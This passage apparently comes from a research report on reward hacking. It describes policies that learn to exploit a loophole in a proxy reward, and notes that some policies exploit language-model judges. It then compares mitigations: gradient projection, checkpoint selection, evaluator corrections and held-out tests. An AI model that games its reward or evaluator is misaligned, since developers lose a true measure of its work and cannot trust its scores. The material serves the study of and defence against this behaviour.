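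In ordinary training, the proxy's reward approached 0.9 within about 50 steps as the policy learned to use the loophole. With K = 1, the reward did not reach that level in 400 steps. With K = 5 or 10, the policy avoided the loophole only until about step 200. If the reported batch size counts answers and not prompts, two passes take about 190 steps, so the last column ends just before the policy starts using the loophole. The results for those two settings may therefore show only that exploitation was delayed.

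This method lacks the guarantee that guided search gives. Guided search also favours certain directions, but it applies that preference to measurements of the evaluator's loss. Deng and colleagues apply theirs to the proxy's gradient, and the part of the gradient that remains can still lower the evaluator's reward. The method works if the exploit requires changes that the clean examples did not. This preliminary study tested only one kind of loophole.

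### What checkpoint selection can achieve

The "Peak" column also shows how much a developer could gain just by keeping the best checkpoint. Ordinary training ended with a true reward of zero, but its best checkpoint scored 0.505. Projection onto trusted directions beat that score by only 0.017 to 0.036. With 1,498 test problems, each score has a random error of about 0.013, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

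Checkpoint selection requires the evaluator to grade relatively few answers. Scoring 300 answers at each of 18 checkpoints means grading 5,400, about 1% of the roughly 500,000 in the earlier medical example. Checkpoint selection also works with any training method and needs no gradient.

But the result depends on the path that training takes along the proxy's gradient. In the quadratic example with η = ½, training from x = −4 passes through −1.5, −0.25 and 0.375 on its way to the proxy's minimum at 1. Of these checkpoints, −0.25 has the lowest evaluator loss, 0.03. On the earlier run from x = 4, the best checkpoint is the last one, with a loss of 0.5. In a network with billions of parameters, a path is very unlikely to pass close to the evaluator's optimum by luck.

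The score of the selected checkpoint is also too high on average. If 20 checkpoints are equally good and each score has an independent random error of 0.02, the highest score will be about 0.037 too high. The developer can correct this by scoring the selected checkpoint again on new questions.

### A separate test for an exploitable evaluator

New questions do not help if the evaluator itself is wrong. One objection to all these corrections is that they turn the evaluator into a training signal, which a policy can learn to exploit as it exploited the proxy.

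The objection is right, because an unbiased correction makes training follow the evaluator's average gradient, including the part that comes from the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose the ideal value of x in the quadratic example is −0.5, while the evaluator's minimum is at 0. Training on the proxy ends 1.5 away from the ideal, and corrected training ends 0.5 away. The correction removes two-thirds of the error, but the rest would not show up in the evaluator's loss, which would already be at its minimum.

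How serious this is depends on the evaluator. If it measures whether a real robot completed its task, the policy has few ways to score well without completing it. A language model that judges essays is much easier to exploit, and some policies have exploited such judges without training on their scores. Replacing a weak judge with a stronger one in training may still be worthwhile, since the remaining errors may be rarer or harder for the policy to find.

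To measure the remaining error, the developer needs a test that played no part in training, the audits, or the choice of checkpoints and settings. A different language model is a weak choice if it shares the evaluator's mistakes. Known answers, complete sets of unit tests and expert judgements are better, because their errors are less likely to match the evaluator's. The developer also needs to use the test sparingly, because repeatedly adjusting training until the test score improves is a way of selecting on that test, and the developer then needs another one.
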